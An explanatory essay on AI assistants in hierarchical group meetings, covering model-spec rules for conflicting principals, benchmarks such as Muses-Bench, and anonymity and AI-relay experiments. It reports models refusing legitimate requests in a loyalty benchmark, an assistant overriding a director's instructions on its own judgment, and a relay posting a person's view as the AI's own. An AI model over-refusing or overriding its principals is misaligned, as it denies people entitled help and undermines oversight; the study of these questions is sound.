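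That last rule makes sense for one person, since someone who asks for a short report and then a long one probably wants the long one. But the list of levels puts all users at one level and has no rule for groups. Suppose the director asks the assistant to leave the faulty component out of the meeting summary, and the junior engineer then asks it to put the component back in. On a literal reading, the engineer wins because he spoke last, and the director could win by asking again. A sensible model might not apply the rule this way, because the Model Spec also requires it to respect the intent behind instructions. Developers rank above users, so a developer could avoid the problem by adding a rule about whose requests prevail.

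The 2026 edition adds considerations that could favor either side. Infobae lists five values, including faithfulness to human intent and respect for people's ability to choose for themselves. Under the new text, the model should also follow relevant social norms and respect privacy when using context. Faithfulness to the director's intent might mean keeping to her agenda, while respect for the junior engineer's choices might mean helping him be heard. The relevant social norm in an office may well be to defer to the boss. thezvi points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in hard cases.

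OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously, and that they should follow the chain of command instead. An assistant would seem to violate this if it decided by itself that the product team needed a fairer discussion and overrode the director's instructions to bring one about.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

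### Adding up what everyone wants

Yang and colleagues give a formal model of an assistant with several principals. Each person i has a utility U_i(a), a number for how well an action a serves them, and a weight w_i, which sets how much their utility counts. The assistant should choose the action that makes

w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

as large as possible, but only from a set of permitted actions. Two kinds of rules restrict that set. Precedence rules forbid the assistant to satisfy a lower-ranked person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone higher up. Access rules forbid it to reveal private information to people who aren't authorized to have it.

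Suppose the director has told the assistant to limit the meeting to confirming Friday's release, and the junior engineer has privately asked it to put the faulty component on the agenda. The assistant has three options. Their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented for illustration.

| Action | Director | Junior engineer | Total with weights of 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm Friday without discussion | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
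| Discuss the component for ten minutes, then let the director decide | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Move the decision to next week | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, the assistant proposes the ten-minute discussion, which gives the engineer most of what he wants and is only slightly worse for the director. Under strict precedence, it confirms Friday, because it may not choose either of the other two options, which satisfy the engineer but leave the director worse off. It never compares the totals, so raising the engineer's 9 to 900 would make no difference.

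The access rule can also change the answer. If the engineer doesn't want the director to know he raised the issue, the assistant has to suggest the discussion without naming him. If that isn't possible, it can't suggest the discussion, even with equal weights.

The model also depends on the engineer telling the assistant something. In Yang and colleagues' version, the assistant learns each person's private information only if that person shares it. If the engineer keeps quiet with both the director and the assistant, the assistant receives only one request and detects no conflict. Equal weights then produce the same result as strict precedence, so they cannot replace an equal opportunity to speak.

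People still have to make the most contentious choices, which are setting the formula's weights and putting the director's and the engineer's utilities on the same scale. If the assistant asked the director and the engineer for their own numbers, both would have a reason to exaggerate. Yang and colleagues avoid these problems by fixing the weights and utilities in advance, and they leave more general ways of combining preferences to future work.

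### A test that rewards obedience to rank

They turned the model into a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 language models on it. In the test of authority, a language model gets requests from several simulated employees at once. For example, a chief executive might want to stop developing a new model and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Each employee has an authority level: 9 or 10 for executives, 8 for vice-presidents, 6 for managers, 4 for senior specialists, 2 for junior ones and 1 for interns. The language model must list the requests it accepts and those it refuses. The correct answer puts the company's overall objective ahead of personal side requests and higher authority ahead of lower.

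The selection score, F1, is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. Suppose the model should accept only the director's request. If it does, it scores 2 / (1 + 1), or 100 percent. If it also accepts the engineer's request, it scores 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67 percent. If it accepts only the engineer's request, it scores zero. The researchers also measured execution, or whether the response met the requirements in the accepted requests, such as a word limit.

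| Model | Selection score | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

The best models can work out whom the rules favor almost every time. GPT-5.2 mostly erred by leaving requests out, accepting fewer than half of those it should have, so a low score doesn't mean that a model sides with junior staff.

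Models carry out requests less accurately when people want incompatible things. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 percent on compatible requests to 86.8 percent on conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 percent. Conflict may not explain the whole drop. When Yang and colleagues gave four models only the highest-ranked people's requests, two improved, one barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. For the last two, the tasks in the conflicting set may have been harder.

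Because the benchmark counts obedience to rank as correct, a high selection score is no evidence that a model treats a group well. The benchmark's designers call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". In real use, they want authority to come from a policy that people can inspect, based for instance on who owns a task or has delegated it, and they want users to be able to contest an assistant's decisions. They warn that using seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

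One of their additional tests shows that the parameter can be changed. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, usually an intern or another junior employee, and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent, which suggests it partly relied on job titles even after being told not to. Still, most of these models would probably follow the junior engineer if he owned the decision about the component and the assistant's instructions made this clear.

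Muses-Bench also tests whether a model can keep information from people who shouldn't have it. In one scenario, the model guards a salary database while unauthorized people pressure it or falsely claim to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for serving people who did have permission. A junior engineer who confides in an assistant has some reason to worry that it may protect privacy less well as a conversation continues, especially if the director keeps asking who is unhappy with the release.

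### Moving the rules outside the model

In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) argue that a model shouldn't be left to decide who has authority. They built software that surrounds the model and enforces the rules itself. One part looks up each person's permissions before the model sees anything. A second works out whose goals come first and instructs separate copies of the model, one for each user, which don't see one another's conversations. A final part checks every reply and replaces it with a refusal if it would leak protected information.

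Their objective is also a weighted sum, but the weights rise with rank. The software converts each person's authority level into a number and divides it by the group's total. In the release example, the director could have level 6 and the junior engineer level 2, the Muses-Bench levels for managers and junior specialists. If the conversion is linear, their weights are 6/8 and 2/8, or 0.75 and 0.25. The ten-minute discussion then scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 = 8.25, more than the 7.5 for confirming Friday. If the software squares the levels first, the weights are 36/40 and 4/40, or 0.9 and 0.1, and confirming Friday scores higher, at 9.0 to 8.1.

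Fan and colleagues allow for both conversions, and a director might never know which one her assistant used. They also make the core goals of the highest-ranked people compulsory. If the director's wish to avoid a discussion is a core goal, the engineer's request fails whatever the weights are. If it is only a preference, his request could succeed. Somebody has to decide how to classify her wish, and that decision can affect the outcome more than the weights do.

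They tested the system with four models on two of the three parts of Muses-Bench. They report that it protected private information against every type of attack and raised accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points. The accuracy gain partly measures how well the system enforces the benchmark's hierarchy, so it isn't evidence of better group decisions. Explicit rules outside the model have an advantage for people low in that hierarchy, because someone can read the rules and object to them. But this helps the junior engineer only if the firm lets him see the rules.

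### Loyalty to one person

Unlike that research, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) starts from an assistant that works for one side, its principal, and talks to a counterparty who may want something else. For example, it might sell a car for someone who has privately told it the lowest price they will accept. The buyer pushes for that number, and the assistant fails if it reveals the price, gives in or hints that the seller is desperate. It also fails if it becomes so guarded that it refuses the seller's own reasonable requests. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers, so the company has a commercial interest in this kind of loyalty.

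Their benchmark has 75 items, and they compared 13 models on a core set of 36. Nine models caused harm in at most about 20 percent of cases, as judged by other language models. Three caused harm in 53.6 to 75.3 percent, almost always by refusing legitimate requests, and one fell in between. The researchers then tried to make models more loyal with written rules and further training, which reduced either leaks or excessive refusals but made the other worse. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 differ in much the same way on Muses-Bench, so an assistant that reliably keeps the junior engineer's confidence may also refuse to tell the team things they are entitled to know.

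Li and Shi call the habit of helping whoever is speaking "precisely wrong" for an agent that represents someone. In the product meeting, whether they are right depends on who the principals are. If the director is the only one, an assistant that helps the junior engineer press his objection is disloyal. If all five people are principals, the assistant is doing its job by helping him, and it would fail by treating him as a counterparty. Some of the benchmark's items involve intermediaries, such as an HR representative or a mediator, but these items test whether the assistant protects other people's confidences, not whether it gives each side a fair hearing.

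### Who holds the controls in ordinary products

For most workplaces, product settings matter more than formal objectives. Vendors revise these settings often, so some of the details here, which are from late 2025, may have changed.

| Product | Who could switch it on | Who could configure it | Who could read its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Microsoft Teams | Participants with a license, if the organizer allowed it | The IT administrator and the organizer | The person who asked the question |
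| Notes in Google Meet | Participants with an eligible account, unless the host restricted it | The IT administrator and the host | The organizer and the guests the organizer shared them with |
| Meeting summaries in Zoom | The host, though participants could ask for one | The account administrator and the host | The host and the people the host shared them with |
| ChatGPT group chats | Anyone who started a group | Members, through instructions for the group | All members |

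In the three meeting products, control depended mostly on who was the host or organizer. A director who called the meeting could switch Copilot off for everyone in Teams, or keep a Zoom summary to herself. The software gave her more control than the other four without her having to tell the assistant that she outranked anyone. If a secretary or a junior colleague had scheduled the meeting instead, they would have had some of that control.

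ChatGPT group chats were much flatter. OpenAI launched them in November 2025 for up to 20 people, and members could invite others with a link. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply, although anyone could call on it by name. It did not use memories from members' private chats. Most members could remove one another, but nobody could remove the group's creator. The junior engineer could have added an instruction for ChatGPT to ask for objections before the group made a decision, but the director could presumably have deleted it.

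## Does anonymity remove the effects of status?

If the junior engineer could object without the director knowing it was him, he would not need help from anyone's settings. Software for this is much older than language models. Since the 1980s, organizations have used electronic meeting systems that let group members type ideas, comments and votes, often anonymously and at the same time. Their designers hoped that hiding names would stop senior people from dominating, and researchers tested this in dozens of experiments.

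### What an electronic meeting system changes

*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) describes a typical session. Members each sit at a computer in a large room and type comments, usually without names. Depending on the system, everyone sees the comments immediately, sees only those that the software or a facilitator selects, or doesn't see them at all. The group then discusses, sorts and summarizes the proposals and chooses among them.

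If the product team used such a system, the director might post the question "What could go wrong if we release on Friday?" and give everyone ten minutes to type. In a spoken meeting, only one person can talk at a time, so nobody else can use the director's 15 minutes. When people type in parallel, she can write as much as she likes without taking time from the others. Hiding who wrote each comment is a separate feature, and so is hiding who is taking part. *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (Hayne, Pollard and Rice, 2003) distinguishes between these two kinds of hiding in describing its own sessions, in which people knew who was in their group but not who had written what.

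| Setup | People type in parallel | Authors hidden | Participants hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken meeting | No | No | No |
| Shared document with names on comments | Yes | No | No |
| Anonymous comments from five people in a room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous form open to a whole department | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the junior engineer says nothing in a spoken meeting but raises the faulty component in an anonymous typed session. He may have needed anonymity, or he may only have needed a moment when nobody else was talking. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the anonymous session with a typed session that shows names. Many experiments instead compared anonymous typing with ordinary conversation, so they could not separate the two explanations.

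Postmes and Lea add that these systems impose a structure, such as separate stages for producing ideas and judging them. They cite a 1992 review of 13 studies, in which groups with a meeting system made better decisions and kept to the task more than groups without one, although they took longer and agreed less. A review of 12 studies of computer-mediated communication in general found no such gain in attention to the task. Those groups also typed and were somewhat anonymous, but they had no set procedure, so Postmes and Lea think the procedure probably kept the meeting-system groups on task. Many experiments put the "anonymous" groups in rooms where members could see and sometimes talk to one another, so these groups may have been hardly more anonymous than the ones without computers.

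### Why the early findings on equality conflicted

The idea that computers might flatten hierarchies goes back at least to Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984). Text leaves out dress, manner and other signs of who is important, so status should have less effect on the conversation.

In *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991), groups of one high-status and three low-status members made some decisions face to face and comparable ones by e-mail. In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular decision, and whoever did so first had more influence than those who followed. By e-mail, participation was more equal and low-status members were also first to argue for a decision, which evened out influence. E-mail ordinarily shows who sent each message, so the result is better evidence for the effects of typing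 than for those of anonymity.

Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, 1995) reports three experiments in which status differences persisted in mixed-status groups, both in person and online. An earlier paper on three-person groups, *Participation Equality and Influence*, had found that using computers did not give low-status members the more equal participation or greater influence that its authors expected. Andrea Hollingshead's 1996 article on "information suppression and status persistence" also found that status differences persisted when groups used computers. Boucher and colleagues list studies on both sides, including one from 1994 in which doctors contributed more to online discussions than lower-ranked staff did.

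*Participation Equality and Influence* offers the explanation that people who knew one another's status used the labels to form impressions of the other members. When people have little else to go on, a label such as "director" may even carry more weight than it would in person. This fits the Air Force experiment by Berger and colleagues, in which sergeants tended to defer more to unseen captains than to unseen airmen. A written channel that shows job titles therefore keeps the information that status effects depend on, according to status characteristics theory.

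Labels may not explain the whole conflict. Members of the groups in the 1991 experiment could learn who had higher status because they also met face to face, yet e-mail still made them more equal. Three of the four members in each group had low status, and it may be easier to speak up with two peers than alone. Hiding the label may also not be enough to hide status. According to Hayne and colleagues, Weisband and her co-authors found that people who used pseudonyms could still correctly identify one another's social status. A comment such as "we can absorb a delay of one week" would largely identify its writer as the director.

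*Leveling the Organizational Playing Field—Virtually* (Rains, 2005) combined 48 experiments that compared groups using a meeting system with groups meeting face to face. The groups using a system had more equal participation and influence, less domination by individual members and more unique ideas. So the equalization effect seems real on average, despite the failures. But these experiments compared whole systems with conversation, so the average doesn't show how much hiding names contributed. Postmes and Lea argue that unequal airtime isn't a problem in these systems even when comments carry names, which suggests that much of the gain in participation comes from letting everyone type at the same time.

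More equal participation also need not help people of low rank, since measures such as the Gini coefficient don't reflect who speaks. *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication* (Tan, Kwok-Kee and colleagues, 1998) examined whether the effect on status depends on national culture, using matching experiments in Singapore and the United States.

### What anonymity adds by itself

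Postmes and Lea collected 12 studies in which anonymity itself varied. In most of them, both conditions used the same software and differed only in whether a name appeared next to each comment. The studies covered 1,432 people in 332 groups. The effect size is a correlation, r, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. A positive r means anonymous groups scored higher.

| Outcome | Studies | Groups | Effect of anonymity (r) | Statistically significant |
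|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 10 | 298 | 0.12 | No |
| Decision quality | 8 | 220 | −0.02 | No |
| Satisfaction | 7 | 223 | −0.01 | No |
| Effectiveness, as rated by members | 3 | 65 | −0.28 | Yes |
| Total comments | 9 | 197 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Critical remarks | 6 | 160 | 0.51 | Yes |

The confidence interval for decision quality runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so a large benefit in groups like these is unlikely. But most of these groups consisted of strangers who met once, for 30 or 40 minutes, and had no manager who could hold a comment against them later. Anonymity might do more for a team in which someone knows about a serious fault and is afraid to mention it.

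The increase in criticism matters most for the junior engineer, and individual experiments show it too. In Jessup, Connolly and Galegher's *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, anonymous members wrote more comments, were more critical and probing, and built on other people's ideas more often. Connolly, Jessup and Valacich varied both anonymity and tone in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (1990). An accomplice in each group typed either supportive or critical comments. The anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the most original solutions and the most comments, but their solutions were no better on average. Members enjoyed the session most in groups that used names and had a supportive accomplice.

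Anonymity's effect on criticism varied a lot between studies. Postmes and Lea found one possible reason in an experiment by Jessup and Tansik (1991), which varied both anonymity and distance. Anonymity made members more critical when they sat close together, but less critical when they were dispersed and couldn't see one another. Across the studies, the average effect was 0.68 where members could identify one another by sight and 0.19 where they couldn't. (One passage in the article reverses these two groups, but the table and the conclusion agree.) Hiding names may therefore matter most when people have to face those they criticize, as the product team would. But this pattern comes from only seven comparisons, and the three without visual contact range from a clear increase in criticism to a clear decrease.

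More criticism is useful only if the group acts on it. In *The Eyes Have It* (1997), one of the studies in the review, McLeod, Baron and colleagues found that people with a minority view argued for it most often in anonymous typed discussions but changed the most minds face to face. An anonymous objection is easier to make, but it may also be easier to ignore because nobody has to look at the person who made it. In the product meeting, a typed comment about the component might get less attention than an engineer who is visibly worried about it.

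### When hiding individuals strengthens the group

The early designers of meeting systems relied on an older psychological idea called deindividuation, which holds that people who feel anonymous become less aware of themselves and less concerned with social rules. Psychologists used the idea to explain mob violence, and the designers hoped the same process would free people from pressure to conform. But Postmes and Lea cite Postmes and Spears, who reviewed 60 studies and found no sign that anonymity generally makes people ignore norms. In some conditions it made groups more influential.

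Russell Spears and Martin Lea had proposed an explanation, now known as the social identity model of deindividuation effects. In *Computer-Mediated Communication, De-Individuation and Group Decision-Making*, they used an early version to explain why groups often reach more extreme decisions by computer than face to face. In this model, people can think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group. In a room, the junior engineer notices that the designer is skeptical and the analyst is bored. These differences are harder to notice when he sees only unsigned text. If he already thinks of the others as his team, he then thinks of them and himself mainly as members of that team, and becomes more inclined to do what he believes its members do.

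The two theories make different predictions about a product team that is proud of never missing a date and another that is proud of catching faults. If anonymity frees people from norms, as the older theory holds, it should lead both teams to raise more objections to a release. If Spears and Lea are right, the second team should raise more, while the first may raise fewer. Later experiments support Spears and Lea, since anonymous members kept more closely to whichever norm the researchers had brought to mind, as long as they identified with the group. Postmes, Spears and Lea ran many of these experiments themselves, often with student groups, so it would be useful to repeat the test in teams with real managers.

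A norm can also be about rank. If everyone on the product team accepts that release dates are the director's business, unsigned comments could strengthen that norm, and the hierarchy would survive even if nobody felt afraid. But anonymity also makes members less accountable to an audience, an effect that Postmes and Lea separate from how it changes the way members see one another. An engineer who privately rejects the norm and keeps quiet only because of his performance review is protected if the director can't tell what he wrote.

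Anonymity should also help the group avoid discounting an objection because a junior engineer raised it. But it does little for someone who assumes the director has already thought of the problem, because that person still knows their own rank.

### Guessing who wrote a comment

All of this assumes that the others don't work out who wrote what. Hayne and colleagues had run more than 200 meetings with anonymous systems and noticed people spending the breaks trying to do that. To measure how well people succeed, they recruited 124 MBA students in 32 teams of three to five, most of whom had worked together for several months. Each team spent 45 minutes typing unsigned comments about privacy and ethics at work. The students then guessed who had written a sample of the comments. They could leave a line blank if unsure, and the researchers promised the best guessers recognition in class.

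On average, 60 percent of a student's guesses were right, or 43 percent if blanks count as errors. Random guesses among the other members would have been right 35 percent of the time. Jokes were the easiest to identify, with 68 percent of guesses correct, while long comments were no easier than short ones. Students said they had recognized one another's grammar and way of writing, but how much a student had previously communicated with the team explained only about 4 percent of the differences in accuracy.

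Anonymous comments are harder to attribute in larger groups. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven workplace groups that discussed topics important to them. Members' guesses about who wrote the comments were right about 12 percent of the time, with group averages from 1 to 29 percent. Hayne and colleagues add that the groups had 13 to 26 members, who had worked together for five years on average, and that random guessing would have been right about 6 percent of the time. So people again did better than chance, but most of their guesses were wrong.

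Averages like these can mislead an individual, because the risk depends on what the comment contains. The director knows which comments she wrote herself, so she has four candidates for each of the others. Suppose she considers them equally likely authors until she reads the comment. For each candidate, she can estimate how likely that person would have been to write those words. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the junior engineer is the author is

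p(junior engineer) / [p(senior engineer) + p(designer) + p(junior engineer) + p(analyst)]

where each p is one of these estimates. The figures in the table are invented to show how quickly the answer changes.

| Unsigned comment | Who could have written it | Director's probability for the junior engineer |
|---|---|---|
| "Have we tested this enough?" | Any of the four, equally | 25% |
| "The component failed more often than our limit allows." | Either engineer, but the senior one supports the release | 0.45 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 90% |
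| "It failed again when I repeated the cold test last night." | Only the engineer who ran the test | 100% |

The software hides the name equally well in each case, but only he could have written the most useful version of the objection. An AI system that rewords comments could disguise his grammar, but not the fact that one person ran the test. Giving all five people the test results before the session would help more, because the designer or the analyst could then also have raised the problem. A less specific comment would be safer too, but the director could dismiss it more easily.

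In a small group, a vote count can also expose individual votes without any guessing. If the system asks each person for a yes or no and four people oppose the release, the director knows how everyone else voted. Anonymity can also weaken over time. McLeod (1997), in *A Comprehensive Model of Anonymity in Computer-Supported Group Decision Making*, treats anonymity as a matter of degree that depends on how well members know one another and can change as they keep working together. Hayne and colleagues report that Craig Scott's participants grew more confident over time about who had written what, though they were generally wrong.

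Hayne and colleagues think wrong guesses about who wrote a comment may be worse than correct ones, because the group then judges an idea by the reputation of someone who didn't propose it. People may accept a bad idea that they attribute to an expert, or reject a good one that they attribute to a newcomer. If the director wrongly decides that the designer wrote the objection, she may dismiss it as the worry of someone who doesn't understand the component. The designer may also be blamed for a comment he didn't make, and if he denies writing it, he narrows the search for the real author.

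### Lost credit, lost accountability and reluctant managers

Suppose the objection stays anonymous and turns out to be right. The team delays the release, fixes the component and avoids a recall. The junior engineer gets no credit, and at the next meeting everyone still expects as little from him as before. Under status characteristics theory, a known record of good judgment is one of the few things that could raise those expectations. Anonymity can therefore protect a single contribution while leaving the status order unchanged. He could claim the comment afterwards, but he would probably do so only if the director had taken it well, and others might claim it too.

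Anonymity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what they write. The team can't tell whether a warning comes from the person who ran the tests or from someone repeating a rumor, which matters in an engineering decision. The director can't go to the author and ask how many units failed. She can only post a question and hope for an unsigned reply, which works reasonably well during the session but badly a week later. This may partly explain why members rated anonymous systems as less effective than named ones, although that result comes from only three studies.

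Managers have further reasons to hesitate. Hayne and colleagues cite Scott's suggestion that the most influential people in a group may see anonymous messages as a threat and try harder to find out who wrote them. The person whose guess matters most to the junior engineer may therefore be the one who tries hardest to identify him. A director may also feel that turning on anonymity means admitting that her team is afraid of her. If she thinks people already speak freely, she will see the drawbacks more clearly than the benefit, and a frightened team is unlikely to correct her.

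In early research quoted by Postmes and Lea, Jessup and his co-authors saw the manager's control as an advantage and suggested that a manager could turn anonymity on for some problems and off for others. Turning it off is sensible when the group needs to know who has which expertise. But if the director can do so whenever the discussion becomes uncomfortable, she can remove the protection just when the junior engineer needs it.

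The person who runs the system may also be able to see more than the participants do. The software that Hayne and colleagues used kept no log of authors, but the researchers still worked out which computer had produced each comment so that they could check the students' guesses. They did this after the students had left and before anyone shut the program down. The researchers had no authority over anyone's promotion, but a director who installs the system, or an IT department that answers to her, might be able to do the same. Before the junior engineer types anything, he needs to know whether his name will appear on the screen and who could recover it.

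## What happens when an AI speaks up for a junior member?

When someone objects to the release in an anonymous comment, the director doesn't know who objects but still knows that somebody does. A group assistant could hide even that by raising the objection as its own. It could write the objection itself without knowing what the junior engineer thinks (an AI-written counterargument), or hear his view in private, reword it and post it without his name (an AI-relayed message). It could also wait until he has spoken, then repeat or endorse his point and credit him (amplification).

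| Intervention | What the assistant might post | What the junior engineer has to do first | Whose view it appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written counterargument | "What would it cost us if a part failed after release?" | Nothing | The assistant's |
| AI-relayed message | "I'm not sure the component is ready for Friday." | Write to the assistant privately | The assistant's |
| Amplification | "The junior engineer said the component isn't ready, and nobody has answered him." | Speak in front of the group | The junior engineer's |

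### A relay that hides the existence of a dissenter

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a text chat for groups of four. An AI agent posted after every eight messages, so that each person could comment about twice before it did.

When the agent's turn comes, the software summarizes the position that at least two of the four members share and checks for an unused private message from the junior member. If there is one, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) rewords the message and posts it. The model's instructions tell it to write "as if it were your own opinion" and to invite the others to respond. If no private message is waiting, the model writes its own counterargument to the shared position, beginning with some agreement and then gently asking a question. The software also compares drafts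 with earlier posts to catch repetition.

The agent's own counterarguments serve partly to hide which posts come from the junior. Without them, every post by the agent would come from the junior, and the system would be an anonymous suggestion box. Groups with the relay exchanged about 65 messages in 20 minutes, which would mean about eight posts from the agent, and the seniors could not tell which of those eight came from a person. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, an earlier description of the design, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) expected this protection to increase psychological safety.

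An AI that posts on behalf of a junior member hides the source of an opinion better than the source of a fact. A post that mentioned last night's failed cold test would still point to the engineer who ran it, just as an unsigned comment would.

### Three seniors, one junior and a bonus

To test the system, Lee and colleagues recruited 96 people in South Korea and randomly divided them into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group spent 20 minutes discussing whom to promote to team leader and 20 minutes discussing which contractor to hire, both imaginary decisions. The seniors' instructions favored a safe, proven option, while the junior's favored a bold one. The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior got a bonus, although the researchers eventually paid everyone the same.

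Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with an AI agent. In 12 groups the agent only wrote counterarguments, and in the other 12 it also relayed messages that the junior sent it privately. Only the juniors in those relay groups knew that the private channel existed. The chat labeled each message "Senior", "Junior" or "AI Agent".

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relay |
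|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions (psychological safety) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Juniors with the relay gave the worst average rating on every question. The seniors' ratings changed little, and groups followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time.

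The column without AI combines all 24 juniors, so it doesn't show where each half started. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had already reported on 48 people in 12 groups who used only the counterarguments. The juniors' average safety rating with the AI was also 4.08, with the same standard deviation, and the other averages match too. The paper almost certainly describes half of the same experiment, so it isn't separate confirmation, but it does show that these 12 juniors averaged only 3.67 without AI. For all 24 to average 4.25, the juniors in the relay groups must have started at about 4.83. So safety ratings rose by about 0.4 points with counterarguments alone and fell by about 1.7 with the relay.

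The fall is large, but it depends on 12 people answering one question. Lee and colleagues' statistical model estimates it at 1.40 points, with a standard error of 0.28. However, the model assumes the same amount of random variation for everyone, while juniors' ratings were about twice as spread out as seniors', so it probably makes the fall look more certain than it is. A simple comparison of juniors in the two AI conditions gives a gap of 0.91 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, which would not be statistically significant by conventional standards. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that this relay makes juniors feel safer, but less support for a precise estimate of the harm.

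The counterarguments did not significantly increase safety either. Their clearest benefit was to juniors' satisfaction. In the 2025 report, average satisfaction rose from 3.92 to 4.68 for the process and from 4.08 to 4.96 for the outcome. Higher satisfaction is only partly good when the seniors still usually win. A director might welcome an assistant that makes people happier about being overruled, but the junior engineer wants the team to take the component seriously. The tasks also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether counterarguments lead to better decisions.

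### Did the relay increase participation?

Lee and colleagues' figures offer little support for their conclusion that relaying messages increased juniors' participation. Juniors sent an average of 15.15 messages with the relay and 15.00 without AI. They typed more with the relay, about 709 characters compared with 578, but that increase was statistically significant only before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

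Seniors in the relay groups also typed more, about 611 characters compared with 537. On these averages, the junior's share of the group's text rose from 26.4 to 27.9 percent, so any increase was mostly group-wide. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether their counts include private messages. If the counts do, some of the extra text never appeared under the junior's label.

Without AI, the juniors already typed slightly more than an equal share, yet they rated their influence at 3.54, while the seniors rated theirs at 5.58. A tool that gets juniors to write more therefore probably addresses the wrong problem.

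### Why the relay may have backfired

In interviews after the sessions, seniors said they gave the AI's posts little weight. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion, and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

The seniors could ignore the agent in both AI conditions, but being ignored affected the juniors differently. When the agent had written the objection, the junior lost nothing if nobody answered. Some even felt less alone, including one in the 2025 report who said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." In the relay groups, the junior knew that the seniors were dismissing a real person's view. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, describe this as a form of invisibility, because the AI hid the author and the AI's low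 standing reduced the message's weight. They argue that a system can protect someone's anonymity while taking away the sense that the contribution is theirs. Their position paper interprets the same experiment and adds no new evidence.

The agent may have been easier to ignore because of its design. Seniors noticed that its position changed with the group's consensus. This follows from its instructions to question any view shared by at least two members. If the junior had won over one senior, the agent might have started arguing against them both.

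Using the relay was also hard work. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send privately, and then wait for the agent's turn. In these groups, eight messages took about two and a half minutes, and by then the others could have moved on. One junior complained that the agent had made an idea sound too formal.

Secrecy is another possible explanation. A junior in a relay group had to hide the channel from the people who would decide on the bonus. Being offered a secret channel may also suggest that disagreeing openly is dangerous. The experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of the waiting, the rewording or the seniors' indifference, because every junior with the relay faced all of them. A better test would include groups in which everyone knows about the channel, and others in which the agent marks relayed posts as coming from a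 person.

The interviews should also be read with some caution. Lee and colleagues illustrate juniors' frustration with the relay by quoting one who said that if the outcome is the same, it is better to decide without the AI. The 2025 report contains a very similar remark, but nobody in that study had a relay.

The setting limits what the results mean for a workplace. The participants were strangers from one country who used pseudonyms, communicated only by text and held their ranks for one session of less than two hours. The bonus in the 2025 report was 5,000 won, or a few US dollars, so much less was at stake than in a performance review. Juniors therefore faced all of the relay's drawbacks but were protected from only a small danger. An engineer who could lose his job might accept being ignored if it kept him safe. Lee and colleagues think a relay could still be useful where organizations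 punish dissent severely. Lee and Lee add that such organizations may be the least likely to adopt one, or may use it to serve the majority.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models could write sharper counterarguments, which might have persuaded seniors who found the posts vague or inconsistent. But better writing might not have swayed seniors who ignored the agent simply because it was an AI.

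### Is it honest to present his view as the AI's own?

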